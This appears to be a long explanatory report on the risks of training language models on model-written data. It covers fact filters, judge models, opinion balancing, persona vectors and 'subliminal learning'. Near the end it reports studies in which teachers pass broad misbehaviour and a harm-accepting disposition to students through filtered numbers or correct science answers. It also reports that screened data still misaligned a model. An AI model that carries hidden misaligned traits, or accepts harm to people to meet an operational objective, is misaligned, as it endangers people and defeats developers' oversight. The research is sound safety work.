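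At first the model learned the format of the questions, and its accuracy on the test facts reached 93%. As it learned the unknown facts, its accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. When the researchers trained it only on known facts, its accuracy stayed at about 96%. The drop therefore came from learning new facts, not from fine-tuning itself. Larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

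The model might have lost accuracy on real facts because it ran out of room to store facts, or because it learned to answer every question even when it didn't know the answer. Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations by teaching the model which countries invented places are in. Some places had names blended from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers. Under either explanation, accuracy should fall equally in both cases. But after a million invented places, accuracy on real facts had fallen by 39 points with the blended names and by no more than 4 with the identifiers.

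With 10,000 places, the damage rose steadily with the similarity between the invented names and real cities, measured inside the model before fine-tuning.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Blended names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Blended names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Blended names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

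The researchers explain this with a simple model of memory. Suppose the model represents each subject as a list of numbers $k$, and each possible answer as a list $u$. It scores an answer by how well the stored link between the two fits. One training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j,\, k_h\rangle,$$

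where $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $\bar{u}$ is the average answer that the model currently predicts, and the angle brackets measure overlap. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" also rises a little for Milan, because the model represents the two names similarly. Enough of these small changes can push "Greece" above "Italy". A random identifier overlaps much less with Milan, so it has much less effect.

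This suggests a remedy, which the researchers call self-distillation. They train the model on known facts until it has learned the format, and save a copy. They then continue training on all the facts, but add a penalty to the loss when the model's probabilities move away from those of the copy. This cut the fall in accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Training only the attention layers, the parts of the model that combine information from different words, also protected the old facts, but the model then learned only about 1% of the new ones.

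The problem also occurs with synthetic data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary training and 1.7 with self-distillation. Some of the errors in Hosen's chatbot may have the same cause, since its training text was full of universities and scholarships that Mistral may not have known. The false claim about Harvard's admission tests may be one of them, because the closest error in the training text was very different. Correcting the conversations would not prevent errors of this kind. Self-distillation would presumably do little to stop a student learning a false statement, because it is designed to let the student learn new statements.

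### Overconfidence

A student may also lose its teacher's uncertainty. Suppose a teacher assigns probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% to three possible years for a battle. A student trained on many of the teacher's answers to this question could learn these probabilities. But developers often collect only one answer to each question, and the student then lowers its loss by putting as much probability as it can on the year in that answer. Someone who asks the teacher several times may get different years and notice the uncertainty, while the student may give the same wrong year every time.

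Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, found this pattern in simple statistical models, neural networks and language models. Training on one answer per question made each student's answers vary too little, but students trained separately differed considerably from one another because each had learned from a different random draw. For linear regression, Cui and Pei proved that this disagreement grows in proportion to the variance of the teacher's answers. Averaging $k$ answers from the teacher reduces the noise in proportion to $1/k$, and they report that corrections of this kind also reduced hallucinations in language models. The error comes from sampling, so it can arise even if the teacher's probabilities are reasonable.

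A teacher model can also pass on misplaced confidence when it scores a student's work. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen and Gemma models answer each question several times. They then calculated whether training on the teacher's probabilities would favour attempts that ended in a right answer or attempts at the same question that ended in a wrong one. It would favour the wrong ones for 22% to 39% of maths questions, and for 38% to 66% of questions on a hard test of specialist knowledge. Larger teachers were not reliably better. On the specialist test, the figure for Qwen rose from 60% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher to 66% with a 32-billion-parameter one. A student trained this way can learn to give false answers that its teacher never wrote, although not every such preference is a serious mistake, because an attempt can contain mostly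 sound reasoning and still end in a wrong answer.

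## The case that checking the text makes it safe to train on

Hosen's scripts checked the training conversations for format, length and duplicates, and the false claim about Australian Medicare passed all three checks. On one view, the only problem is that the checks missed the claim. The argument is that a student model learns what its training text contains, so if a developer removes the false, slanted and callous passages, the student won't have those faults, whether a person or a model wrote the text.

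The view that checking the text makes it safe fits most of the evidence that students learn errors, since a student cannot learn a false sentence deleted before training. It does not cover the errors that Kaplan and colleagues produced by teaching models true facts. Otherwise, whether it holds depends on how many faults the checks find and which ones they miss.

### Writing from a source passage

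A developer can prevent some errors by giving the teacher model a passage to write from. The teacher then has less need to supply names and dates from its parameters, and anyone can check its statements against the passage. Errors in the passage can still carry over, and the teacher can misread the passage or add to it. In the samples that Yang's team and Wang's team checked, about 94% of the statements passed.

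*It's All Training* measures what a student gains from such text by comparing models trained only on SYNTH, a dataset that PleIAs generated from Wikipedia articles, with models trained on far more text, much of it from the web. The researchers picked 500 of the Wikipedia subjects at random and asked each model about them. They split the answers into single facts and checked each fact against the article on that subject. Precision is the share of facts that the article supports, leaving out those it neither supports nor contradicts.

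| Model | Training tokens (billions) | Supported | Contradicted | Not in the article | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 350M parameters | 200 | 32.4% | 17.3% | 48.3% | 65.1% |
| SmolLM2, 360M | 4,000 | 26.0% | 16.0% | 58.0% | 61.8% |
| SYNTH, 600M | 158 | 42.1% | 11.0% | 47.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3, 600M | 36,000 | 31.1% | 16.3% | 52.6% | 65.7% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 5,000 | 27.3% | 8.0% | 64.7% | 77.4% |
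| SYNTH, 13B (1B used per token) | 50 | 46.0% | 10.3% | 43.6% | 81.7% |
| OLMoE, 7B (1B used per token) | 5,100 | 33.1% | 7.0% | 59.9% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-MoE, 16B (2.8B used per token) | 2,000 | 36.9% | 7.6% | 55.5% | 82.9% |

The 600-million-parameter SYNTH model was much more precise than a Qwen model of the same size that had trained on over 200 times as many tokens. The largest SYNTH model scored about a point lower on precision than its two rivals, which is within the margin of error, although the paper's text describes SYNTH models as the most precise in every size class. It contradicted Wikipedia more often than its rivals did, but its precision stayed close to theirs because it also stated many more facts that Wikipedia's articles support.

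The SYNTH models had an advantage on these subjects because they had trained on roughly a hundred questions about each passage of the same articles. On 600 Wikipedia subjects outside the dataset, the largest SYNTH model declined to answer 67% of the time, up from 20%, and the precision of its remaining answers fell from 82% to 62%. OLMoE declined 7% of the time and kept a precision of 81%. Accurate training text therefore taught the SYNTH model facts about the subjects in that text but did not make the model reliable on others.

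PleIAs also trained a model of the same 600-million-parameter design on English Wikipedia itself. After extra fine-tuning to answer questions, that model scored 16 to 17 points below the SYNTH model on multiple-choice tests. Text written from Wikipedia is unlikely to be more accurate than Wikipedia, so SYNTH's advantage probably came from the form of its text, not its accuracy. The worked reasoning in SYNTH does not explain the advantage, because a model trained on the same questions and answers without the reasoning did about as well on these tests (41.8% against 42.2%), though it scored about two points lower on open-ended questions.

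The reasoning in SYNTH contains symbols that mark a step as certain or uncertain. The students learned to use them, and in all but the smallest model the symbols carried information. When uncertain marks outnumbered certain ones in the largest model's reasoning, the share of supported facts in its answer fell from 50% to 41%. For the 600-million-parameter model, it fell only from 44% to 40%. A developer could use such marks to pick out doubtful text for checking, but most of the text marked certain would still need a check.

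### Splitting text into single claims

A page with forty statements is rarely all true or all false, so fact-checking systems usually split it up first. One model rewrites the text as a list of short claims that each make sense on their own. Another finds evidence for each claim and marks it as supported, contradicted or neither.

Models now split text into claims well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted and found one that misstated the original text. Another 13 were accurate but unclear without the surrounding sentences. Splitting helps most with dense text. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that splitting raised accuracy by 25.8 percentage points on complex scientific statements and by 0.2 points on a dataset whose sentences already made one claim each. In one scientific example,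 the verdict depended on whether a type of brain cell degenerates in the way the sentence said, and the checker got this right only after the splitter had isolated it. CREDENCE takes the majority verdict of the parts, which suits a benchmark, but a developer cleaning training text would want to act on a single false part.

Systems that check text claim by claim are less reliable at judging the claims than at splitting the text into them. The best system in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) averaged 71.4% balanced accuracy, which is the mean of its accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones. Guessing would score 50%. If the system were equally accurate on both, it would accept about 29% of the unsupported claims and reject about 29% of the supported ones.

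Verdicts can also change between runs. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to compare claims with the passages cited for them. Repeating the same requests changed 10% to 14% of the verdicts but moved the overall rates by no more than four percentage points. The error rate from such a system is therefore more reliable than its choice of which claims to delete.

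A checker can find no evidence for or against some claims. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) sorts the errors of three older chatbots into types. Wrong names, dates and other single details made up 48% of the errors and are the easiest to repair, since replacing the detail makes the sentence true. About 14% concerned things that do not exist, such as a famous "airplane kick" by the footballer Lionel Messi. A sentence like that has no correct version, so a filter has to delete it. Other statements, such as the claim that Messi sings to his family at home, might be true, but no web page shows whether they are.

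### Agreement across samples and the model's own confidence

Some checks need no source. If a teacher model is guessing a birth year, it will give different years when asked again. A developer can therefore sample many answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. This quantity, called semantic entropy, is zero if all the answers agree. If ten of fifteen answers give 1985 and five give 1987, it is 0.64.

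A model that repeats the same wrong answer also has an entropy of zero. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated the two kinds of error. They had four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer science and trivia questions. They then sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all the answers agreed. They scored each detection method by the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

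| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probability the model gave to its answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |

Semantic entropy detected varying errors better than the other methods but was close to useless on repeated ones. The model's own confidence did a little better on repeated errors but was still weak. Varying errors became much rarer in larger models, while the number of repeated ones stayed about the same or rose slightly. This is bad for synthetic data because these checks miss consistent errors, and results from Krestnikov's small models and Slocum and colleagues' documents suggest that students learn those errors most readily.

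Examining a second model's internal activity made repeated errors easier to detect. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise wrong answers from the internal activity of the model that wrote them, then added a classifier that used a different model's activity as it processed the same answer. On a dataset not used in training, the first classifier alone scored 0.69 to 0.79 on repeated errors, and the pair scored 0.79 to 0.88. The second model helped because models often have different misconceptions. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

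### A second model as judge

The simplest check is to ask a second model whether a statement is true. Without a source, that model can only compare the statement with what it learned in training, so its mistakes depend on that training. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used two models to label 540 generated sentences. A DeepSeek model called 44.7% of the counterfactual sentences factual, while a Kimi model called 44.4% of the factual sentences counterfactual. As filters, the DeepSeek model would keep much of the false text, and the Kimi model would discard much of the true text.

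In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), where a student model learns from a stream of true and false claims, two small judges behaved more like the Kimi model, accepting few false claims but also rejecting many true ones, especially those that conflicted with what the judges had learned. The researchers then added a check on how far each claim departs from the student's existing knowledge, and let claims with evidence from a source bypass the judge. Together, these changes cut false claims from 21–23 to 5–9 per thousand claims learned, and more than doubled the number of updates the student learned. A strict judge without a source would probably do the most damage to text about rare or recent facts.

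Developers often choose a judge from a different company than the teacher, hoping the two will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) partly supports this choice, since it found that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, share more errors. But accurate models also share more errors with one another, so the best available judge may share the most errors with a strong teacher.

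Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculated how much a difference in model family is worth. Suppose two models wrongly accept a share $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and the correlation between their mistakes is $\rho$. The share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, both accept 4% of the claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%, and with 0.26, 8.2%. Those correlations are the averages the researchers measured within and across model families, respectively, using classifiers that read the internal activity of 15 open models. The measured share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for pairs within a family and 8.9% for pairs across families. With a different type of classifier,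 it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer gains more by picking an accurate judge than by picking one from another family.

This seems to conflict with the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found, but the tests differ. Their second model had to produce the same wrong answer every time without being shown it, while the models in the later study only had to accept a false claim they were shown. A model may well accept a wrong birth year that it would never have written. The later study is closer to what a filter does, though its models judged fixed claims. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's writing.

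They also offer a check that needs no answer key. It pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both must have made the same mistake. The check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because neither model contradicts itself.

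### How much a filter leaves behind

A short calculation shows why shared mistakes matter. Suppose 15% of a teacher's documents are false, close to the share in which Yang's audit found an error in the smaller training run. A filter catches 80% of the false documents and wrongly discards 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 documents, 30 of the 150 false ones and 765 of the 850 sound ones remain, so 3.8% of what is left is false. In general, if a share $e$ is false, and the filter catches a share $c$ of the false documents and discards a share $d$ of the sound ones, the share of false documents left is

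$$\frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c) + (1-e)(1-d)}.$$

Now suppose the checker has half of the teacher's misconceptions and misses every document that contains one. It misses 75 of the false documents and catches 80% of the other 75, which leaves 90 false documents. With the same 765 sound documents, 10.5% of the remaining text is false. The filter has removed 145 documents but lowered the error rate by less than a third.

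A second checker helps much only if it misses different errors from the first. If it also catches 80% of errors and discards 10% of sound text, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first checker's, the 3.8% falls to 0.9%. If it shares the first checker's misconceptions, the 10.5% falls only to 10.2%, and another 10% of the sound text is lost. The developer may not notice, because both checkers will report that the text is nearly clean.

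Filtering also changes the mix of errors. It removes most one-off guesses, but the misconceptions that both models share remain in every document that mentions the subject. A student trained on the filtered text will probably make fewer errors overall, but its training data will still contain those misconceptions and little that contradicts them.

A developer can also keep doubtful text and reduce its influence. Nadăs and colleagues describe SunGen, a method that gives suspect examples a lower weight in the training loss. A sound document flagged by mistake then still contributes to training, but an error that the checker misses keeps its full weight.

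### Human readers

People can look things up, and their misconceptions differ from a model's, so human checking is the best way to find out what an automatic filter misses. But people are slow and don't always agree. Mishra and colleagues' annotators took about ten minutes to mark the errors in each chatbot response and earned $3.50 per response. Two trained annotators agreed on whether a sentence contained an error 75.1% of the time, and on the exact type of error 60.3% of the time.

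At that speed, reading 3,000 answers once would take 500 hours and cost $10,500, which is affordable for a sample but not for a training set of a million answers. Developers can instead have people check a filter by reading some of the answers it kept and some it discarded. If they read only the discarded answers, they would learn how often the filter is too strict but would miss the bad answers it lets through.

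### A test on a television manual

*Winning Big with Small Models* (Lewis, White and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these options directly by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3-8B to answer questions about a Samsung television from passages of its manual. People wrote 534 of the training questions, and Llama-3-8B answered them. The researchers left these answers as they were, corrected them by hand, or had a larger model correct them. In other training sets, a model wrote both the questions and the answers from the manual, and GPT-4o corrected the answers.

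They asked each model 50 human-written questions and scored it by the share of its claims that the manual supports. Three annotators also read 100 answers from most of the models and counted how many contained information that is not in the manual.

| Training data | Claims supported | Answers with unsupported information |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 90.8% | 13 |
| Human questions, uncorrected answers | 88.0% | not counted |
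| Human questions, answers corrected by hand | 88.1% | 14 |
| Human questions, answers corrected by Llama-3-70B | 82.0% | not counted |
| Human questions, answers corrected by GPT-4o | 89.7% | 13 |
| GPT-4o questions and answers | 91.2% | 9 |
| Llama-3-8B questions and answers | 92.1% | 7 |
| Llama-3-8B questions and answers, plus 100 examples without an answer | 94.6% | 6 |

Models wrote the answers in every set, although the study is sometimes summarised as synthetic data beating human data. The fairest comparison is between the two sets in which Llama-3-8B wrote the answers and GPT-4o corrected them, because these differ mainly in who wrote the questions. The model-written questions gave the better result, even though there were fewer of them. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this may be because the human questions were more varied.

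The result only partly supports the view that checking makes text safe. Corrected model-written text did no harm and may have helped. But correcting the answers by hand raised the score by only 0.1 points, and corrections by Llama-3-70B lowered it by 6 points. The highest score came from adding examples where the passage did not contain the answer and the right response was to say so. The model trained with those examples was the only one to give significantly more good answers than the original. With so few test questions, the smaller gaps in the table could be chance.

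### Training on deliberate fiction

Training on entirely fictional text can even make a student more accurate. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, used invented people to teach a model to write biographies. They first trained a LoRA add-on on facts about these people. They then froze it and, with it still in place, trained a second add-on to write biographies. Finally, they discarded the first add-on, which held the invented facts.

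The researchers made several versions of the first add-on. One might contain only the birth year of Avery Linwood, an invented person, and another only the birthplace. The biography for each version included only the facts in that version. The second add-on could therefore lower its loss only by using what the first had stored, not by memorising a biography or inventing typical details. After the first add-on was removed, the second used what the original model had stored about real people. The researchers report more accurate biographies, medical answers and short answers than earlier methods produced.

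A truth filter would have deleted all of these training examples. The researchers say that fictitious data normally makes models less factual, so the result doesn't justify ordinary training on fiction. But it suggests that accuracy depends on more than whether each training sentence is true. Like the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues, it shows that how the training text relates to what the student has already learned also matters.

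### Opinions

Subjectivity classifiers sort statements into facts and opinions, which helps a fact-checker choose what to check and helps a developer find the opinions they want to deal with. Mishra and colleagues included "subjective" statements in their list of error types, such as the claim that Messi is the best footballer in the world, and these made up 6% to 10% of the errors they found. They would remove such statements from an answer meant to be factual. That rule makes less sense for a training set, which can reasonably include reviews and editorials.

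Factual claims are hard to separate from opinions automatically. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models can identify verifiable statements. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a balanced accuracy of 68% to 81%, depending on the prompt and on whether it judged whole sentences or single facts. Each mistake means either fact-checking an opinion or leaving a factual claim unchecked.

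Stance classifiers estimate which side a text takes on a given proposition, such as closing city centres to cars. Counting the results over a whole corpus can reveal a lean that no single document shows. However, someone must first list the propositions, and the classifier will miss a lean on any question not listed. The classifier may also be biased itself. Trhlik and Stenetorp averaged two classifiers because one erred to the left and the other to the right.

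After finding the opinions, a developer can delete them, attribute them or balance them. Deletion can create a slant, even though it looks like the most neutral option. Suppose 500 documents favour closing city centres to cars and 500 oppose it. If the classifier detects 80% of those in favour and 50% of those against, deletion leaves 100 for and 250 against, so a balanced set becomes 71% against. Deletion also leaves the student with less text about why people disagree.

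Attribution means rewriting "Large cities should close their centres to cars" as "Many urban planners argue that large cities should close their centres to cars," which is a factual claim about planners that someone can check. An automatic checker may still check the wrong part. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) found that models asked to confirm what a person believes often judge whether the belief is true instead, although a single instruction reduced this. It is also uncertain how much attribution protects the student. Slocum and colleagues found that models learned false facts about equally well whether the documents credited the facts to a famous institution or to nobody, and the same could be true of opinions.

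Balancing keeps the opinions, but someone has to decide their proportions. Equal space for every position makes a fringe view look common. Proportions based on public opinion depend on the country and year chosen, and those based on expert opinion depend on which experts are chosen. In practice, the developer makes this decision, sometimes without realising it. The people who label examples for a stance classifier determine which texts it labels neutral, and a developer who asks an LLM judge whether a text is balanced adopts whatever midpoint that model learned. Publishing the list of propositions and the intended proportions would at least let outsiders object to them.

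### Moral departures

Developers screen for harmful text with safety classifiers, models trained to recognise categories such as violence, fraud or dangerous medical advice. These classifiers work well on openly harmful text. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) ran Meta's Llama Guard and a GPT-4o judge on datasets of bad medical and financial advice, and both flagged between 76% and 99% of the examples. On datasets that stated a false but harmless-looking claim, Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% and the judge at most 1.2%. A developer therefore can't use a safety classifier to tell whether text is accurate, whether or not it flags the text.

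General categories also miss answers that break one developer's own rules. For example, "Keep the money, they will never notice" is unlikely to count as dangerous. Critique against written principles is meant to catch such cases. Anthropic introduced a version of it in 2022, called constitutional AI. The developer writes the principles, and a model compares each draft answer with one of them, explains how the draft falls short and rewrites it. Given a principle against encouraging dishonesty, the model would rewrite the answer above to recommend telling the shop. Because the principles are written down, people can debate them. But the model still has to recognise that a principle applies, and if it also wrote the draft, it may miss the same problem twice.

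Selecting text by its moral content does affect the student. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the discussion of AI in pretraining text and found that this changed how often the resulting base models chose misaligned actions, meaning actions that go against their developers' intentions. It is difficult to predict which text will have such an effect, and *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a language model to do so. The developer asks the model whether training on many examples like a given one would contribute to broad misbehaviour, rather than whether the example itself is harmful, and removes the examples it flags.

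### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are another way to estimate the effect of training text in advance. They use the numbers inside a model instead of another model's opinion of the text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how they work. The developer starts with a description of a trait in plain language, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A model then produces one set of answers that show the trait and another that suppress it. If $h$ is the list of numbers that represents an answer at some layer of the model, the persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

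$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}.$$

To screen a training example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the developer also has the model write its own answer $y_0$ to the same prompt, and calculates

$$\frac{\bigl(h(x,y) - h(x,y_0)\bigr)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

A high score means the training answer lies further towards the trait than the model's own answer, so training on it would probably push the model that way. The score can flag examples that a content filter would pass. In *Concept Influence* (2026), removing high-scoring examples reduced sycophancy in a fine-tuned Qwen model more than removing examples picked by influence functions, an older technique that estimates how each training example changes a model's output. On the datasets of opinions and medical advice, persona scores performed best of the methods tested.

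Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that false facts also affect the scores. Training sets whose answers were more wrong scored higher for dishonesty, overconfidence and scheming. But when the researchers presented the same false fact in two ways, the scores were about equal, even though one version changed the model's behavior more. For that comparison, they subtracted the score of a matching dataset that stated the truth, and a developer with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't have one. The method also needs access to a model's internal activity, and it covers only the traits that someone thought to describe.

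In tests at Anthropic, training data that had passed a safety screen still misaligned a model (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, 2026). Passing a screen therefore doesn't guarantee that text is safe to train on. Researchers have also tested filters on traits that the text never mentions.

### Finding model-written text in a corpus

A developer who can't check everything might prefer to remove all model-written text from web data. Most detectors rely on such text being unusually easy for a language model to predict. DetectGPT makes small changes to a passage and measures how much less probable it becomes. Binoculars compares the predictions of two related models. Watermarking instead has the generating model leave a statistical pattern in its word choices, so it helps only if the company that runs the model cooperates.

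These methods judge single passages, whereas *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole collection. It uses three statistics: the variety of the collection's vocabulary, how quickly rare phrases run out, and how much each document's predictability varies across three small language models. It then compares the results with a sample of older human text. For text from four small generators, the chance that a model-written document scored higher than a human one was between 81% and 97%. None of the generators was close to current models, whose writing may be harder to detect.

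False alarms are especially common in repetitive human writing. The first version of SynthSentry flagged 21% of legal, clinical and encyclopedic text at a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean text. Setting the threshold from a separate sample of clean text lowered this to about 4%, but most of these texts came from templates that imitate such writing, so results could differ for real contracts and clinical notes. Without the usual speedups, the three models also need 3,674 to 7,047 hours on one processor core per billion tokens, and pretraining sets contain trillions of tokens.

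Removing too much text can also keep a model from learning facts. The researchers mixed eight invented facts into a small collection that was 70% model-written, removed the highest-scoring parts, and trained a model on the rest. The model recalled nearly all the facts until they had removed 75% of the collection. It then lost some because the filter had started to delete the documents that stated them. The model-written text had not stopped the model from learning the facts before any text was removed, so this test could not show any benefit from removing it.

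Even a perfect detector would only show whether a person or a model wrote a text. A developer who filtered with it would remove a model's accurate summary of a treaty and keep a person's false account of it. In Yang's audit, synthetic pages contained errors several times as often as web pages, so removing model-written text could still be reasonable when it was written from memory. If it was written from a source, the developer would lose mostly accurate text.

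## The case that values pass through correct and neutral text

A student model can pick up its teacher's preferences even from text with no faults for a filter to catch, such as lists of random numbers or correct answers to physics questions. If this happens in ordinary distillation, a developer judging a training set needs to know which model wrote it as well as what it contains.

### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

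Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported this effect, known as subliminal learning, in 2025. *Nature* published their study in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Their best-known experiment had four steps:

1. They gave a teacher model a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, stating that it loved owls.
2. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers.
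3. They discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the remaining replies, without the system prompt, and asked it in many different ways for its favourite animal.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, report that these students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with code and worked maths solutions. In another test, they fine-tuned a teacher to misbehave broadly, had it write numbers, and removed any numbers with negative associations. Students trained on the remaining numbers still picked up the misbehaviour.

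The signal is very hard to find by inspecting the data. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from those of a teacher without the preference. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Yet after training on numbers from a teacher prompted to love Donald Trump, a Qwen student mentioned Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers.

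Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random parameters. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why, summarised in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026). If teacher and student start from the same parameters, training the student on the teacher's outputs will, under suitable conditions, move the student's parameters in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about.

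A simplified version uses a squared-error loss. Suppose the teacher's parameters have moved from the shared starting point by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Its outputs then differ from the original model's by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ records how much each output changes with each parameter. One small training step towards those outputs moves the student by $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between the two movements is

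$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, even if the training text is only numbers. A student that started from different weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee doesn't hold. The theorem doesn't rule out transfer between such models, and it doesn't predict how strongly a trait will show up in any student's answers.

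### How numbers can carry a preference

Most of the numbers in these lists are the same whichever animal the teacher prefers. Schrodi and colleagues had several teachers always choose their most probable next token and found that their outputs were nearly identical. The outputs differed only at a small set of divergence tokens, where two teachers given the same preceding text would write different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts that leaving these tokens out of the student's loss removed most of the transfer.

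This locates the signal but doesn't explain why a different number would make a student prefer cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on steering vectors, which researchers calculate much like persona vectors but add to a model's internal activity to change what it writes. Blank and colleagues found that a system prompt about loving cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector.

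Adding the vector makes the word "cat" more probable. It also slightly shifts the probabilities of many unrelated tokens, including numbers, in ways specific to that model. A student can predict the teacher's numbers better by learning the vector, which also makes it prefer cats.

Blank and colleagues tested this by intervening in both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. When they undid the corresponding change inside a trained student, more than half of its preference disappeared. The explanation also predicted which traits would pass. For Qwen2.5-7B, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make the original model name those animals, and students did not acquire those preferences from numbers either.

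In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed models' favourite animals without a teacher model. They generated uniformly random numbers, estimated how training on each one would affect the model's choice of animal, and left selected numbers out of the loss. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs with the same recipe. This preliminary result supports the idea that the links between numbers and animals are accidents of a particular model's parameters.

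The student may also acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) tested 30 colours, 30 animals and 30 cities in several models. For example, numbers from a teacher prompted to prefer emerald raised the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75% of 900 evaluations, at least one other trait gained more than the teacher's. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's known trait could therefore miss a related one.

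### Correct answers to science questions

Few developers train models on random numbers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained students on more realistic data, correct answers to science questions. The students were built on different models from the teacher.

The researchers started with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and 22 scenarios that each end in a choice between accepting and avoiding harm. They trained one copy, the harm-accepting teacher, towards the harmful choice and another, the harm-avoiding teacher, towards the safe one. They then tested the models on ManagerBench, where a model runs an operation and must choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original model avoided harm in 51% of cases, the harm-accepting teacher in 25% and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56%. Neither teacher differed significantly from the original on tests of knowledge, instruction-following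 and refusal of harmful requests, so a developer who checked only for refusals would have had no reason to reject the harm-accepting teacher.

The teachers then answered 16,364 science, technology, engineering and mathematics questions, writing out their reasoning. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher answered correctly, with one correct answer from each teacher. They checked some answers against an official key and had a Gemma model compare the others with reference answers. The students therefore trained on the same questions, and the answers contained no harmful requests or refusals.

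All three student models moved towards their teacher's disposition. The two with the largest differences were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B:

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, harm avoided | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, harm avoided | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The students also got better at science questions, so a developer who looked only at that intended skill would have considered the distillation a success. The teacher's disposition had no consistent effect on whether students complied with harmful requests, so the change was narrower than a general loss of safety. The safer teacher was not better in every respect, since its students also gave up their objective more often when only property was at risk.

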